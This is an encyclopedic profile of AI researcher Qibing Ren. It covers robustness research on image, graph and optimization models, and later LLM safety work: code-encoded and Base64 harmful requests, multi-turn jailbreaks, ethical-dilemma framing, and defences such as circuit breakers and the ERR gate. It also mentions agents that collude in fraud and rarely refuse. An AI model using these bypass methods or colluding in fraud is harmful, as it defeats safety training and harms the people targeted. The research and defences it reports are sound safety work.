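# Qibing Ren: doctoral research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and AI safety work at Shanghai AI Laboratory

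## Education, laboratories and publication record

Qibing Ren (任麒冰) is an artificial intelligence researcher from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in China. Ren earned a bachelor's degree there and, as of December 2025, was a doctoral candidate under Lizhuang Ma. Ren's papers are all co-authored, and most are about how AI models behave on inputs their developers did not plan for. Since 2022, Ren's research has moved from image and graph models to the language models behind chatbots, and then to groups of AI agents that cooperate in fraud and misinformation. In 2025, Ren also contributed to two projects at the company MiniMax that aimed to make models more capable.

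### Basic terms

Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly on altered or unusual inputs. The classic test uses an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the usual mathematical form, an attacker starts with an image x that a model f correctly labels y, and looks for a change δ, no larger than a small limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. If ε is small enough, the two images look the same to a person.

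That definition does not carry over neatly to a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Its input has no pixels to alter slightly, and the failure that matters is often that it answers a request it should refuse. Developers therefore use safety training to teach these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training examples can cover only some of the ways a person might phrase one. Researchers call a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it later receives a distribution shift. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a simple case from earlier work, in which a harmful request can get past a model's safety training if the user first converts it to Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable run of letters and digits. The model can still decode the request, but its safety training does not extend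 to the encoded form.

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave badly, to find and fix weaknesses. The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Ren's more recent papers deal with LLM agents, which are language models that take actions in an environment, such as posting or sending messages, as well as answering. A chatbot can write a scam message on request, but an agent can also send it, read the reply and try again.

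### From the university to Shanghai AI Laboratory

Ren's personal homepage lists a bachelor's degree from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, doctoral study in the university's DMCV lab, and time at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the technology companies MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance. Ren is also class leader, a student role, in the university's Wu Wenjun Honorary Doctoral Program. The homepage gives no start or end dates for the doctorate or the periods in industry. Ren does not connect any paper with Tencent or ByteDance, so there is no public account of the work done there.

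The earliest entries in *Qibing Ren*, Ren's page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, are from 2022: a preprint on attacks against optimization software and three conference papers on the robustness of image and graph models. Junchi Yan co-authored all four. Yan works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where Yan's group, ReThinkLab, is part of the department of computer science and engineering, according to a former doctoral student's online CV, *Work experience*. Ren and Yan went on to write papers together on other topics, and Yan is a co-author of ten of the fifteen papers in Ren's record so far.

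Ren's doctoral advisor, Ma, is at the same university. They first appear as coauthors on the March 2024 preprint of *CodeAttack*, a study of harmful requests written as computer code. This doesn't establish when Ren's doctorate began, since students often publish with other people before they publish with their advisor. Ma was a corresponding author, one of the people responsible for answering readers' questions about a paper, on *CodeAttack* and on both of Ren's 2025 studies of collusion (secret coordination among agents).

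Jing Shao, of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Laboratory), was the other corresponding author on those three papers. The laboratory studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models. In July 2025 it published a long technical report on the risks of frontier AI, and Ren led the section on collusion.

It is unclear when Ren began working at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but Ren was there by January 2024. That month, Lu, Qian and colleagues (2024) published *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, a comparison of leading models that Shao co-led with Zhenfei Yin. According to its contribution statement, Ren was a member of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and all the work took place at the laboratory. The same footnotes name eleven other universities, so working at the laboratory under a university's name was evidently common. Ren may well have been doing so when *CodeAttack* came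 out in March 2024, though that paper lists Ren under the university alone. Both affiliations appear in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, July 2025) and *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, November 2025).

The January 2024 report also contains Ren's first documented work on the safety of language models. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4, Google's Gemini and six open-source models on some 230 hand-written cases covering text, code, images and video. Ren designed and ran all the cases on trustworthiness in writing code, and analysed them with Hongzhi Gao. These cases included requests for programs with toxic, discriminatory or extremely dangerous purposes. Gemini Pro was good at writing code but poor at recognising harmful requests, and it sometimes gave a dangerous answer outright. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2 did much better.

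The method was qualitative, and its scores only rank the models against one another. For n models, each one's score was 100 × (n − average rank) / (n − 1), so a model that ranked first on every case would get 100 and one that always came last would get 0. The scores do not measure how often a model gave a harmful answer, which *CodeAttack* measured two months later as the attack success rate.

### Work at MiniMax

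The two MiniMax papers came out in May and June 2025, just before the first collusion study. Both are about reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results on a task and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) presents a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. MiniMax released the model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. Long chains require a lot of computation with standard softmax attention, because the model compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. MiniMax used lightning attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to length, in seven of every eight blocks of the network and kept softmax attention in the eighth. M1 has 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active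 for any one token, and it accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. For an output of 100,000 tokens, it needs about a quarter of the computation of DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese reasoning model of the time.

The team also changed the training algorithm. To save effort, it used each batch of attempts for 16 rounds of updates, during which the model drifts away from the version that produced the attempts. Algorithms of this type correct for the drift using the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the older version. Under the common methods, a token in a successful attempt stops contributing once its ratio passes a set limit. The MiniMax team found that this discarded rare but useful tokens such as "However" and "Wait", where a model goes back to check its work. The team's algorithm, CISPO, caps the ratio and keeps the token. In a test on a smaller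 model, using problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, CISPO matched a rival method, DAPO, in half as many training steps.

M1's full reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 processors, which cost $534,700 to rent. That figure covers only the last stage of training. Before that stage, the team trained the underlying model on another 7.5 trillion tokens of text.

The company put its own name on the paper instead of listing individual authors. A January 2026 copy of dblp's *Qibing Ren* page lists 99 contributors to the paper, including Ren, alphabetically by given name. The list breaks off at Y, so the full list very probably has more than a hundred names. Ren describes the paper as team work and does not specify an individual role.

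*One RL to See Them All* (2025) has ten authors, including Ren and Lizhuang Ma, and is about vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Earlier reinforcement-learning projects had mostly trained such models either to reason, for example about a chart or a science question, or to perceive, for example by finding an object in a photograph. The team wanted to do both in one run, but the tasks need different scoring. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, whereas a box around an object can be nearly right. Boxes are usually scored by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect box scores 1. If the threshold for a reward is low, inaccurate boxes are rewarded almost as much as accurate ones. If it is high, a model at the start of training gets no reward and has nothing to learn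 from. The team therefore began with a low threshold and raised it in three stages.

The team trained the Orsta models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 47,700 examples of eight tasks. On MEGA-Bench, a collection of more than 440 visual tasks, the smaller Orsta scored 38.31, against 35.07 for the model it started from. The team also compared mixed training with reasoning-only and perception-only training at an equal budget. The mixed model matched or beat both specialists on five of ten benchmarks and came close on the others. The gain is modest, but the mixed model lost little despite having less training on each task than a specialist.

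### Publications and stated aim

Ren is an author of fifteen papers, counting a preprint and the conference paper that grew out of it as one. Ren is first author of six and shares first authorship equally on at least three of those.

| Year | Paper | Subject | Ren's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* | Image and graph robustness | First of 4 |
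| 2022 | *DICE* | Image robustness and privacy | First of 5 |
| 2022 | *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* | Image robustness | Second of 3 |
| 2023 | *ROCO* | Robustness of optimization software | Fourth of 9 |
| 2024 | *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* | Comparison of models | Alphabetical list |
| 2024 | *Certified Robustness on Visual Graph Matching* | Image and graph robustness | Fourth of 5 |
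| 2024 | *CodeAttack* | Safety training | First of 7 |
| 2025 | *LLMs Know Their Vulnerabilities* | Safety training | First of 10 |
| 2025 | *One RL to See Them All* | Capability | Sixth of 10 |
| 2025 | *MiniMax-M1* | Capability | Alphabetical list |
| 2025 | *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* | Collusion among agents | First of 7 |
| 2025 | *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Risks of advanced AI | Alphabetical list |
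| 2025 | *When AI Agents Collude Online* | Collusion among agents | First of 6 |
| 2026 | *TodoEvolve* | Planning by agents | Seventh of 8 |
| 2026 | *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* | Safety training | Fifth of 6 |

*LLMs Know Their Vulnerabilities*, the most prominent paper on Ren's publication list, won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

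Ren writes on the homepage that the aim of this work is to "train superintelligent AI that is both 'smart' and 'safe' for human goodness." Ren also lists an interest in human-computer interaction, AI alignment and AI safety, and mentions developing multimodal systems, which handle images and other media as well as text. The MiniMax papers fit the "smart" half of the aim, and most of the others fit the "safe" half. Ren has published very little about how the two halves relate, and there seems to be no interview, talk or essay in which Ren discusses it further. Some safety researchers avoid capability work because they think it brings dangerous systems closer, while others think advanced models have to be built in order to make them safe. Ren's stated aim is compatible with the second view, but Ren does not argue for that view on the homepage.

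Two more papers have appeared in 2026. *TodoEvolve*, a February preprint whose authors include Yan, is about how agents plan their work. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, listed on Ren's ACL Anthology page, is a red-teaming study by Shei Pern Chua, Zhen Leng Thai, Kai Jun Teh, Xiao Li, Ren and Xiaolin Hu, who placed harmful requests inside ethical dilemmas. Neither Ma nor Shao is an author of either paper, which may or may not mean that Ren has changed workplace. There seems to be no public notice of a completed thesis or a new post.

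## Robustness of image and graph models

Ren's earliest papers are about software that recognises images, matches points between them or solves planning problems. The first appeared in June 2022 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The last of these came out in 2024, after Ren had started working on language models.

### Matching points between photographs

Given photographs of two different horses, a person can easily match left ear to left ear and tail to tail. Visual graph matching is the same task for a computer. Researchers mark keypoints on each image and join them with lines to form a graph, a network of nodes and edges. A deep graph matching model learns to compare the nodes, so that an ear pairs with an ear, and the edges, because the line from ear to eye should look much the same in both pictures. It then matches every keypoint with exactly one partner. This rule makes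 errors spread, since a keypoint matched with the wrong partner leaves another without the right one. *Graph Matching with Bi-level Noisy Correspondence* (2022) makes the same point about mislabelled keypoints, where one bad pair can upset the whole alignment.

Other researchers had already attacked graph matching in general. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Graph Matching* describes an attack that pushes nodes into crowded regions of a graph, where they are hard to tell from their neighbours. In *Integrated Defense for Resilient Graph Matching* (2021), Jiaxiang Ren (not Qibing Ren), Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence against changes to a graph's structure. Researchers had paid much less attention to graphs built from photographs.

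In *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* (2022), Qibing Ren, Qingquan Bao, Runzhong Wang and Yan designed an attack that can change both an image's pixels and the positions of its keypoints. Each pixel value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and each keypoint can move by up to 8 pixels in each direction in an image 256 pixels wide. Moving the keypoints also changes the graph that the software builds on them.

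The defence starts from adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. Its aim, in symbols, is

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

As before, x is the input, y the correct answer, δ the attacker's change and ε the limit on it. The bars around δ denote its size, here the largest change to any single value. θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and f_θ for the model with those settings. The loss, ℓ, is higher the worse the model's answer, and E is the average over the training examples. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer chooses θ to keep the average loss low even on these worst cases.

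Developers can't solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximate the solution using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input value affects the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and moves the result back within the limit whenever it exceeds it.

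Ren and colleagues included the moved keypoints in this training and added a penalty aimed at keypoints that look alike, such as two legs of a table, which a model easily confuses. They tested the resulting method, ASAR-GM, on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 categories. They started from NGMv2, an existing model that matched 80.4% of keypoints correctly without an attack.

| Model | Accuracy under a 50-step attack on pixels | Accuracy under a 50-step attack on pixels and keypoints |
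|---|---|---|
| NGMv2, no defence | 23.94% | 21.46% |
| NGMv2, adversarial training on pixels only | 70.5% | 54.09% |
| ASAR-GM | 70.58% | 69.6% |

Moving the keypoints does little extra harm to the undefended model, because the altered pixels have already caused most of its errors. It has a larger effect on the model trained to resist only altered pixels, which loses 16 percentage points, while ASAR-GM loses one. Results vary widely between image pairs. On one pair of horse photographs, the undefended model matched 8 of 10 keypoints before the attack and none after it, while the defended model still matched 8. On a pair of photographs of people, the attack cut the undefended model's matches from 12 of 14 to 1, and the defended model matched only 4.

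A defence can look strong only because it makes the gradient useless to an attacker. To check for this, the team built attacks using the undefended NGMv2 and tried them on ASAR-GM, which still scored 73.23%. If ASAR-GM's robustness came only from an unusable gradient, these attacks should have lowered its score more than direct attacks did, but they lowered it less.

Defences of this kind usually reduce accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, but one version of ASAR-GM scored 81.14% on them, slightly above the original model. Moving the keypoints at random during training did not produce this gain, and moving only the locations at random cut accuracy to 70.91%. The version that scored 81.14% fell to 67.42% under a one-step attack, so the 69.6% under the stronger 50-step attack evidently belongs to a different version.

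Later models have scored higher than ASAR-GM on ordinary images. OpenCodePapers' *Graph matching on Pascal VOC*, a ranking of published results, lists ASAR-GM at 81.15%, the method from the paper on mislabelled keypoints at 82.67%, and *GMTR* (2023), a transformer-based model, at 83.6%. The ranking does not cover accuracy under attack, which is the subject of the ASAR-GM paper's main result.

### Misleading features and image frequencies

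Adversarial training makes a model more robust but doesn't explain why it was fragile. *DICE*, which Ren wrote with Yiting Chen, Yichuan Mo, Qitian Wu and Yan for the 2022 KDD conference on data mining, approaches that question through causal learning. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to recognise grass instead of cows, because the two appear together in the training data. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut. *Alleviating privacy attacks via causal learning*, by other researchers, describes causal models, which instead base their output on relationships between features and outcome that should still hold when the data change.

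*DICE* estimates the confounders, the background factors that produce misleading associations, and adds them to the training images. If grass appears with every label, for example, a model gains nothing by relying on it. The privacy in the paper's full title refers to protecting personal data by adding noise to it, so that a model trained on it learns little of use. Chen, Ren and Yan, who had all worked on *DICE*, criticised its method a few months later in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022). They wrote that it used the same confounders for every class of image and had no theoretical guarantee.

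Chen and colleagues' paper, a Spotlight at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, is about convolutional networks, a standard type of image model. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying broad patches of light and dark and high frequencies carrying sharp edges and fine texture. A popular hypothesis was that these networks are fragile because they rely on high-frequency detail that people barely notice. Earlier studies had mostly split the frequencies into "low" and "high" by hand and tested each half. Chen and colleagues used the Shapley value to measure each frequency's contribution separately.

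The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. Take just two players, the low frequencies L and the high frequencies H. Suppose a model's score for the correct label rises by 6 points with L alone, by 2 with H alone and by 10 with both. If L joins first, L adds 6 and H adds the remaining 4. If H joins first, H adds 2 and L adds 8. The Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all possible orders, so L gets (6 + 8)/2 = 7 and H gets (4 + 2)/2 = 3. The two values add up to the full 10. For n players the formula is

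φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

where i is the player, V is the score that a group of players achieves, S is the group already present when i joins, and the sum runs over all n! orders. A frequency has a negative value if it tends to push the model away from the correct label. Even a 32-by-32 image has 1,023 frequency components besides its average brightness, far too many for anyone to try every order, so the team averaged over a random sample of orders.

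On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary model got most of its score from low frequencies. The contribution of high frequencies averaged close to zero on clean images and clearly below zero on attacked ones, but after adversarial training it averaged close to zero on both. Chen and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes a model more robust by discarding high-frequency information, which would also explain why it somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. They describe the same high frequencies both as barely used by the ordinary model and as having a remarkable positive effect, which is not quite consistent. Both descriptions may be true of different images, since large positive and negative values can average out to nearly zero. The helpful frequencies were mostly low in one photograph of a goldfish, but in a photograph of a shark they included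 the high frequencies that formed its outline.

Adversarial training protects CIFAR-10's vehicle classes better than most of its animal classes. The more high frequencies affected the ordinary model's performance on a class, for better or worse, the less accurate the adversarially trained model was on that class under attack. The correlation was −0.8765, though across only ten classes.

The team then used the negative frequencies in adversarial training. They added to each image some of the frequencies that had misled the model on other images of the same class, so that it would learn to link these with the correct label. Computing them for 3% of the training images was enough. The improvements were small. Under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network at its best point in training rose from 46.52% to 47.17%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from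 83.83% to 81.57%. With a different form of adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose by one point and clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. A larger network gained 1.75 points, and an older design, VGG16, gained nothing in one of its two tests. Suppressing high frequencies did worse than leaving them alone, which is evidence against the idea that high frequencies are the whole problem.

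A later study, *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024), also applies Shapley values to image frequencies, across many models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Low frequencies were again generally more robust, but no model could reach high accuracy with them alone.

### Testing optimization software

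An attack on an image has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. This limit has no obvious equivalent for a program that schedules jobs or plans delivery routes, because almost any change to the problem can change the best solution, and computing that solution to check is often impractical. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*. Han Lu and Zenan Li, who contributed equally, wrote the preprint with Runzhong Wang, Ren, Yan and Xiaokang Yang. Xijun Li, Mingxuan Yuan and Jia Zeng joined them for the 2023 conference version, *ROCO*.

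The attacker may make only changes that cannot make the best solution worse. In the travelling salesman problem, where the aim is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, the attacker may halve the length of a road. Suppose the best tour is 100 kilometres long and a program finds one of 105. After the attacker halves a road, the best tour is at most 100 kilometres, but the program now returns one of 110. Its error has grown from 5 kilometres to at least 10, and the increase from 105 to 110 is enough to show that the error has grown, even if the length of the best tour is unknown. In job scheduling, the attacker removes rules about which jobs must come before others, because removing rules cannot delay the earliest possible finish.

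The attacker does not need access to the program's internal workings. In the main version of the attack, a separate model learns through reinforcement learning which changes do the most harm. On problems with 20 cities, the attack made tours 13% longer for a simple method that always goes to the nearest unvisited city, and 0.1% longer for LKH3, a much better program. Halving the lengths of randomly chosen roads made tours shorter on average, as expected, so the damage came from which roads the attacker chose.

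The abstract reports a drop of more than 20% for Gurobi, a leading commercial program, within a fixed time limit. That figure evidently comes from a harder variant of the maximum coverage problem with extra constraints. On the maximum coverage problem itself, which involves choosing a few sets that together cover as much as possible, Gurobi lost only about 1.4% on the largest examples and was the most robust of the four programs, while the open-source program CBC lost 27%.

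Later work has used *ROCO* as a baseline. In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked neural programs that balance several goals, such as distance and cost. Their attack did more harm than *ROCO*'s on most problems, though *ROCO*'s still did well on a few. The new attack uses the gradient of the program it targets, so it works only on neural networks, whereas *ROCO* can attack any program that returns a solution.

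### From surviving attacks to proven guarantees

All the accuracy figures so far were measured under particular attacks, and a better attack might lower them. One of Chen and colleagues' models scored 49.87% under 20 steps of PGD and 46.52% under AutoAttack, with the same limit on how much the input could change. A certified defence does give a guaranteed minimum accuracy, because it comes with a proof that no change within a certain distance, by any method, can alter the model's answer.

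Randomized smoothing is a widely used way to get such a proof. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input can shift the votes only so far, and a large enough majority will survive it. According to AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), it was then the only certified defence that worked at the scale of ImageNet. The standard formula for the safe distance, or radius, is

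R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of votes for the winning answer and p_B is the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the vote is 90% to 10%, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image alters each of its 3,072 values by about 3 steps out of 255, less than half of what the attacks above allowed. More noise can increase R, but it also makes the model less accurate. Developers estimate the vote shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

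A proof like this requires an exact statement of what the attacker may change. Ren's early papers all set a limit of this kind, such as 8 steps for a pixel, 8 pixels for a keypoint or a fixed number of altered roads. Ren's next papers study requests to a chatbot, which have no comparable limit.

Huaqing Shao, Lanjun Wang, Yongwei Wang, Ren and Yan extended such guarantees to visual graph matching, Ren's first topic, in *Certified Robustness on Visual Graph Matching via Searching Optimal Smoothing Range* (KDD 2024). Unlike an image classifier, which chooses a label for one image from a fixed list, a matching model takes two images and has 3,628,800 possible answers for ten keypoints. The votes may therefore scatter so widely that no answer has a majority. To address this, the team grouped similar matchings and certified that the answer would stay within a group, which is a weaker guarantee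 than certifying an exact matching. They also replaced independent noise with noise correlated across keypoints, which preserves more of the graph's structure, and searched for the range of noise that best balanced accuracy and certified distance.

Other researchers have since combined certification with the causal approach of *DICE*. *Certified causal defense with generalizable robustness* (2025) starts from the observation that misleading associations often change between datasets. A model that relies on them may then answer wrongly, which gives a certified radius of zero, or correctly but with less confidence, which gives a smaller radius. In the example above, if the winning share fell from 90% to 70%, the radius would fall from 0.64 to 0.26.

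## Whether safety training covers unfamiliar requests

Ren began working on language models in Jing Shao's group at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with the January 2024 comparison of leading models by Lu and colleagues. It found that better coding skill did not mean greater safety. Llama-2, one of the safer models, was the weakest at coding of the four compared. Similarly, in chemistry, Gemini Pro had good knowledge of compounds but often failed to identify dangerous ones.

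In the next two papers, Ren and co-authors asked whether models that refuse ordinary harmful requests also refuse requests in forms their safety training did not cover. *CodeAttack* (Findings of ACL 2024) found that refusals learned from ordinary language carried over poorly to code in the GPT, Claude and Llama models of 2023. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in conversations of several turns.

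Ren, Li and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between two sets of training text. A model learns about harmful subjects, and everything connected with them, from a large part of the web, but its safety training consists mostly of single questions with single answers. If that is the cause, developers should be able to narrow the gap by broadening the safety training, and the team tried this.

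### A defence for longer conversations

The team took 600 harmful instructions from the training data of an existing defence. They first removed any overlap with HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that they used for testing. From the 600 instructions they produced 1,680 multi-turn safety examples. A grading model found the point in each conversation where a reply first became harmful, and the team put a refusal there. A model trained on these examples should learn to stop partway through a conversation, even after several harmless answers. The team also mixed in two ordinary instructions for every safety example, a common precaution against a model that refuses too much. (The appendix gives the number of conversations collected as 1,000, which does not match the 1,680 in the main text.)

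They used the examples for both ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write the refusal word by word, and a method called circuit breakers. Circuit breakers work on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which its layers convert a text. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They trained a model so that its representations of harmful content moved away from their original values, while those of harmless content stayed much the same. When such a model starts a harmful answer, it no longer has the internal state it would need to continue. In principle this depends on what the model is about to produce, not on how the user phrased the request, so it might also work on requests unlike those in training. A simpler alternative is to monitor the representations, without changing them,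 and halt the model when a harmful pattern appears.

Ren, Li and colleagues compared these defences on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. They also tried two defences that leave the model unchanged.

| Defence on Llama-3-8B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Rewording the request before the model reads it | 54% |
| Adding protective text to the prompt | 54% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the new multi-turn examples | 32% |
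| Circuit breakers with single-turn data | 28% |
| Circuit breakers with the new multi-turn examples | 16.5% |

The new examples clearly helped the circuit breakers, cutting the attack success rate by about two-fifths. Their effect on ordinary fine-tuning is harder to judge because the team did not report results for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on single-turn data. Circuit breakers with the old data did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning with the new data. But the half-point steps in the results suggest that the test used 200 requests, in which case the difference is only eight requests and could be chance.

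The defence also made the model less useful. The appendix reports scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), MT-Bench (conversation quality, scored out of 10) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

| Llama-3-8B | Attack success rate | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78% | 77.9% | 58.5% | 6.6 | 66.5% |
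| Fine-tuned with 500 safety examples | 34% | 75.5% | 55.5% | 6.1 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned with 1,680 safety examples | 32% | 73.3% | 52.4% | 6.0 | 66.9% |

The first 500 examples brought nearly all the gain in safety. The remaining 1,180 lowered the attack success rate by only two more points and roughly doubled the losses in mathematics and programming, so adding more data of the same kind was a poor trade-off. General knowledge scores did not fall. The team reports these capability scores only for ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much ability the circuit-breaker model lost in reaching 16.5%, the best safety result. The team suggests that reinforcement learning might improve the trade-off by rewarding the model for each turn of a conversation instead of giving it a fixed refusal to copy.

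### Weaknesses in the evidence

GPT-4o, a language model, scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. To check these scores, the team collected ten human judgements per response and took the majority view. On Llama-3-8B, people judged 80% of the attacks successful and GPT-4o 74%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 70% for people and 74% for GPT-4o. Those errors are tolerable, but two other automatic graders put the Llama-3-8B figure at 58% and 100%, so attack success rates from studies with different graders are hard to compare.

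More seriously, the team tested the defence against the same kind of attack that had produced its training data. They removed the overlap with HarmBench, so the model had not seen the test questions, but it had seen many conversations of the same type. Adversarial training on images has the same weakness. The results show that a developer can repair a known gap with a modest amount of data, but they are weak evidence that the repaired model would refuse harmful requests in another unfamiliar form.

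*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) concluded that the original robustness claims for circuit breakers may be too high. The re-test assumed an attacker with access to the model's internals, so its results may not apply to people who only type requests.

The models in the study are now old, the most recent being GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and a preview of OpenAI's o1, all from 2024. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Chua, Thai and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Ren co-authored, includes a re-run of the multi-turn test with different questions. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 39% of the requests, against 84.5% in the original study. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, but much of the difference probably comes from the questions, the grading and other settings. This makes it hard to tell from the figures whether newer models have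 improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 37% in the re-run, against 78.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original, but that fall is no larger than GPT-4o's.

### Publication and award

Ren and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that others could use their method for getting around safety training against commercial models. They argue for publishing it because people normally use chatbots in conversations of several turns, and developers need to know about the risks there to reduce them. They also cite the safety examples as a defensive use of the same research. They promised to inform the major developers before publication, but the paper does not confirm that they did.

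The argument is stronger for publishing the finding than for releasing the tools. Developers can act on a private report, and outside researchers need enough detail to check a result, but the team also released its code to everyone. However, most developers of open models have no single safety team to notify, and public training examples are useful to them.

ACL's online record for Ren and colleagues confirms the paper's 2025 Outstanding Paper Award, which Ren's homepage describes as "top 0.3%", without saying of what. By one count there were 26 Outstanding Papers that year. The program chairs' message in ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025) gives three totals that could serve as the denominator:

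| Total | Number of papers | 26 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Unique submissions | 8,360 | 0.31% |
| Papers whose authors went on to commit them to the conference | 5,501 | 0.47% |
| Papers accepted to the main conference | 1,699 | 1.5% |

Ren's figure is correct as a share of all submissions but slightly generous as a ranking, because Best Paper awards rank above Outstanding ones. Still, the committee gave only 39 awards across the best, outstanding, social-impact and resource categories, less than 0.5% of submissions. The special theme of the 2025 meeting was generalization, or how well language models perform on data unlike their training data. The paper addresses the same problem in safety training.

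### Newer models and newer defences

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gap has narrowed for some models but has not closed. Chua and colleagues found that ethical dilemmas could lead models to answer requests they would normally refuse. The attack success rate ranged from 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 87% for GLM-4-Plus, a Chinese model. All the models faced the same questions, so this range is better evidence than a comparison between studies. The authors take this to mean that some forms of safety training protect against the problem, although they don't identify which. The comparison includes no models from 2026.

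*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft, describes language models as still "highly susceptible" to attacks on their safety training. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 5 defences and concluded that work on defences lags far behind work on attacks. One reason is that a defender has to block every way through, because an attacker needs only one. Fine-tuning is among the most common defences and adds little overhead once a model is in use, but developers have to repeat it for every model. Xu and colleagues also warn against relying on the attack success rate alone, because two attacks with the same rate may exploit quite different weaknesses, and an attack with a high rate may not work consistently when repeated.

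Safety training may also fail to cover settings other than conversation. In Ren's 2025 experiments with groups of agents, the models rarely refused to commit fraud.

### Explaining instead of refusing

The paper on ethical dilemmas, which appeared at ACL in 2026 and whose authors are mostly at Tsinghua University, also proposes a defence. Refusing to discuss dilemmas is a failure too, because a philosophy student or a doctor may have good reason to ask about a hard moral choice. But a harmful request in the same setting can look very similar.

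The defence, Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), therefore trains a model to choose between two kinds of response. The model gives practical help if doing so would not cause harm. Otherwise, it explains the ethical question and the arguments on each side, but gives no steps that anyone could follow. To make the training data, Chua and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write reasoning and a suitable response for harmful and harmless dilemmas.

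ERR also changes how the model works internally. On Llama-3.1-8B, the team found that an internal signal associated with refusal appeared in the early layers when the model read a harmful dilemma. The signal weakened in the middle layers and did not prevent a harmful answer. They placed a small classifier, the gate, at layer 12, before the signal fades. The gate estimates how likely it is that the request has a harmful purpose. From layer 16 onwards, small added components called adapters correct the model's processing, and the gate sets the strength of the correction. For each layer,

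output = W·h + (g + m) × A(h)

where h is the layer's input, W the original model's weights, A(h) the adapters' correction, g the gate's estimate between 0 and 1, and m an optional minimum strength. If m is 0 and the gate gives 0.9, the layer adds nine-tenths of the correction. If the gate gives 0, the layer behaves exactly as it did in the original model, so a harmless request should cost nothing in usefulness.

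The team trained the gate first, with a penalty for any value above zero on harmless requests, then froze it and trained the adapters. If they had trained both together, the model could have lowered its penalty by keeping the gate shut, which would have switched off the defence.

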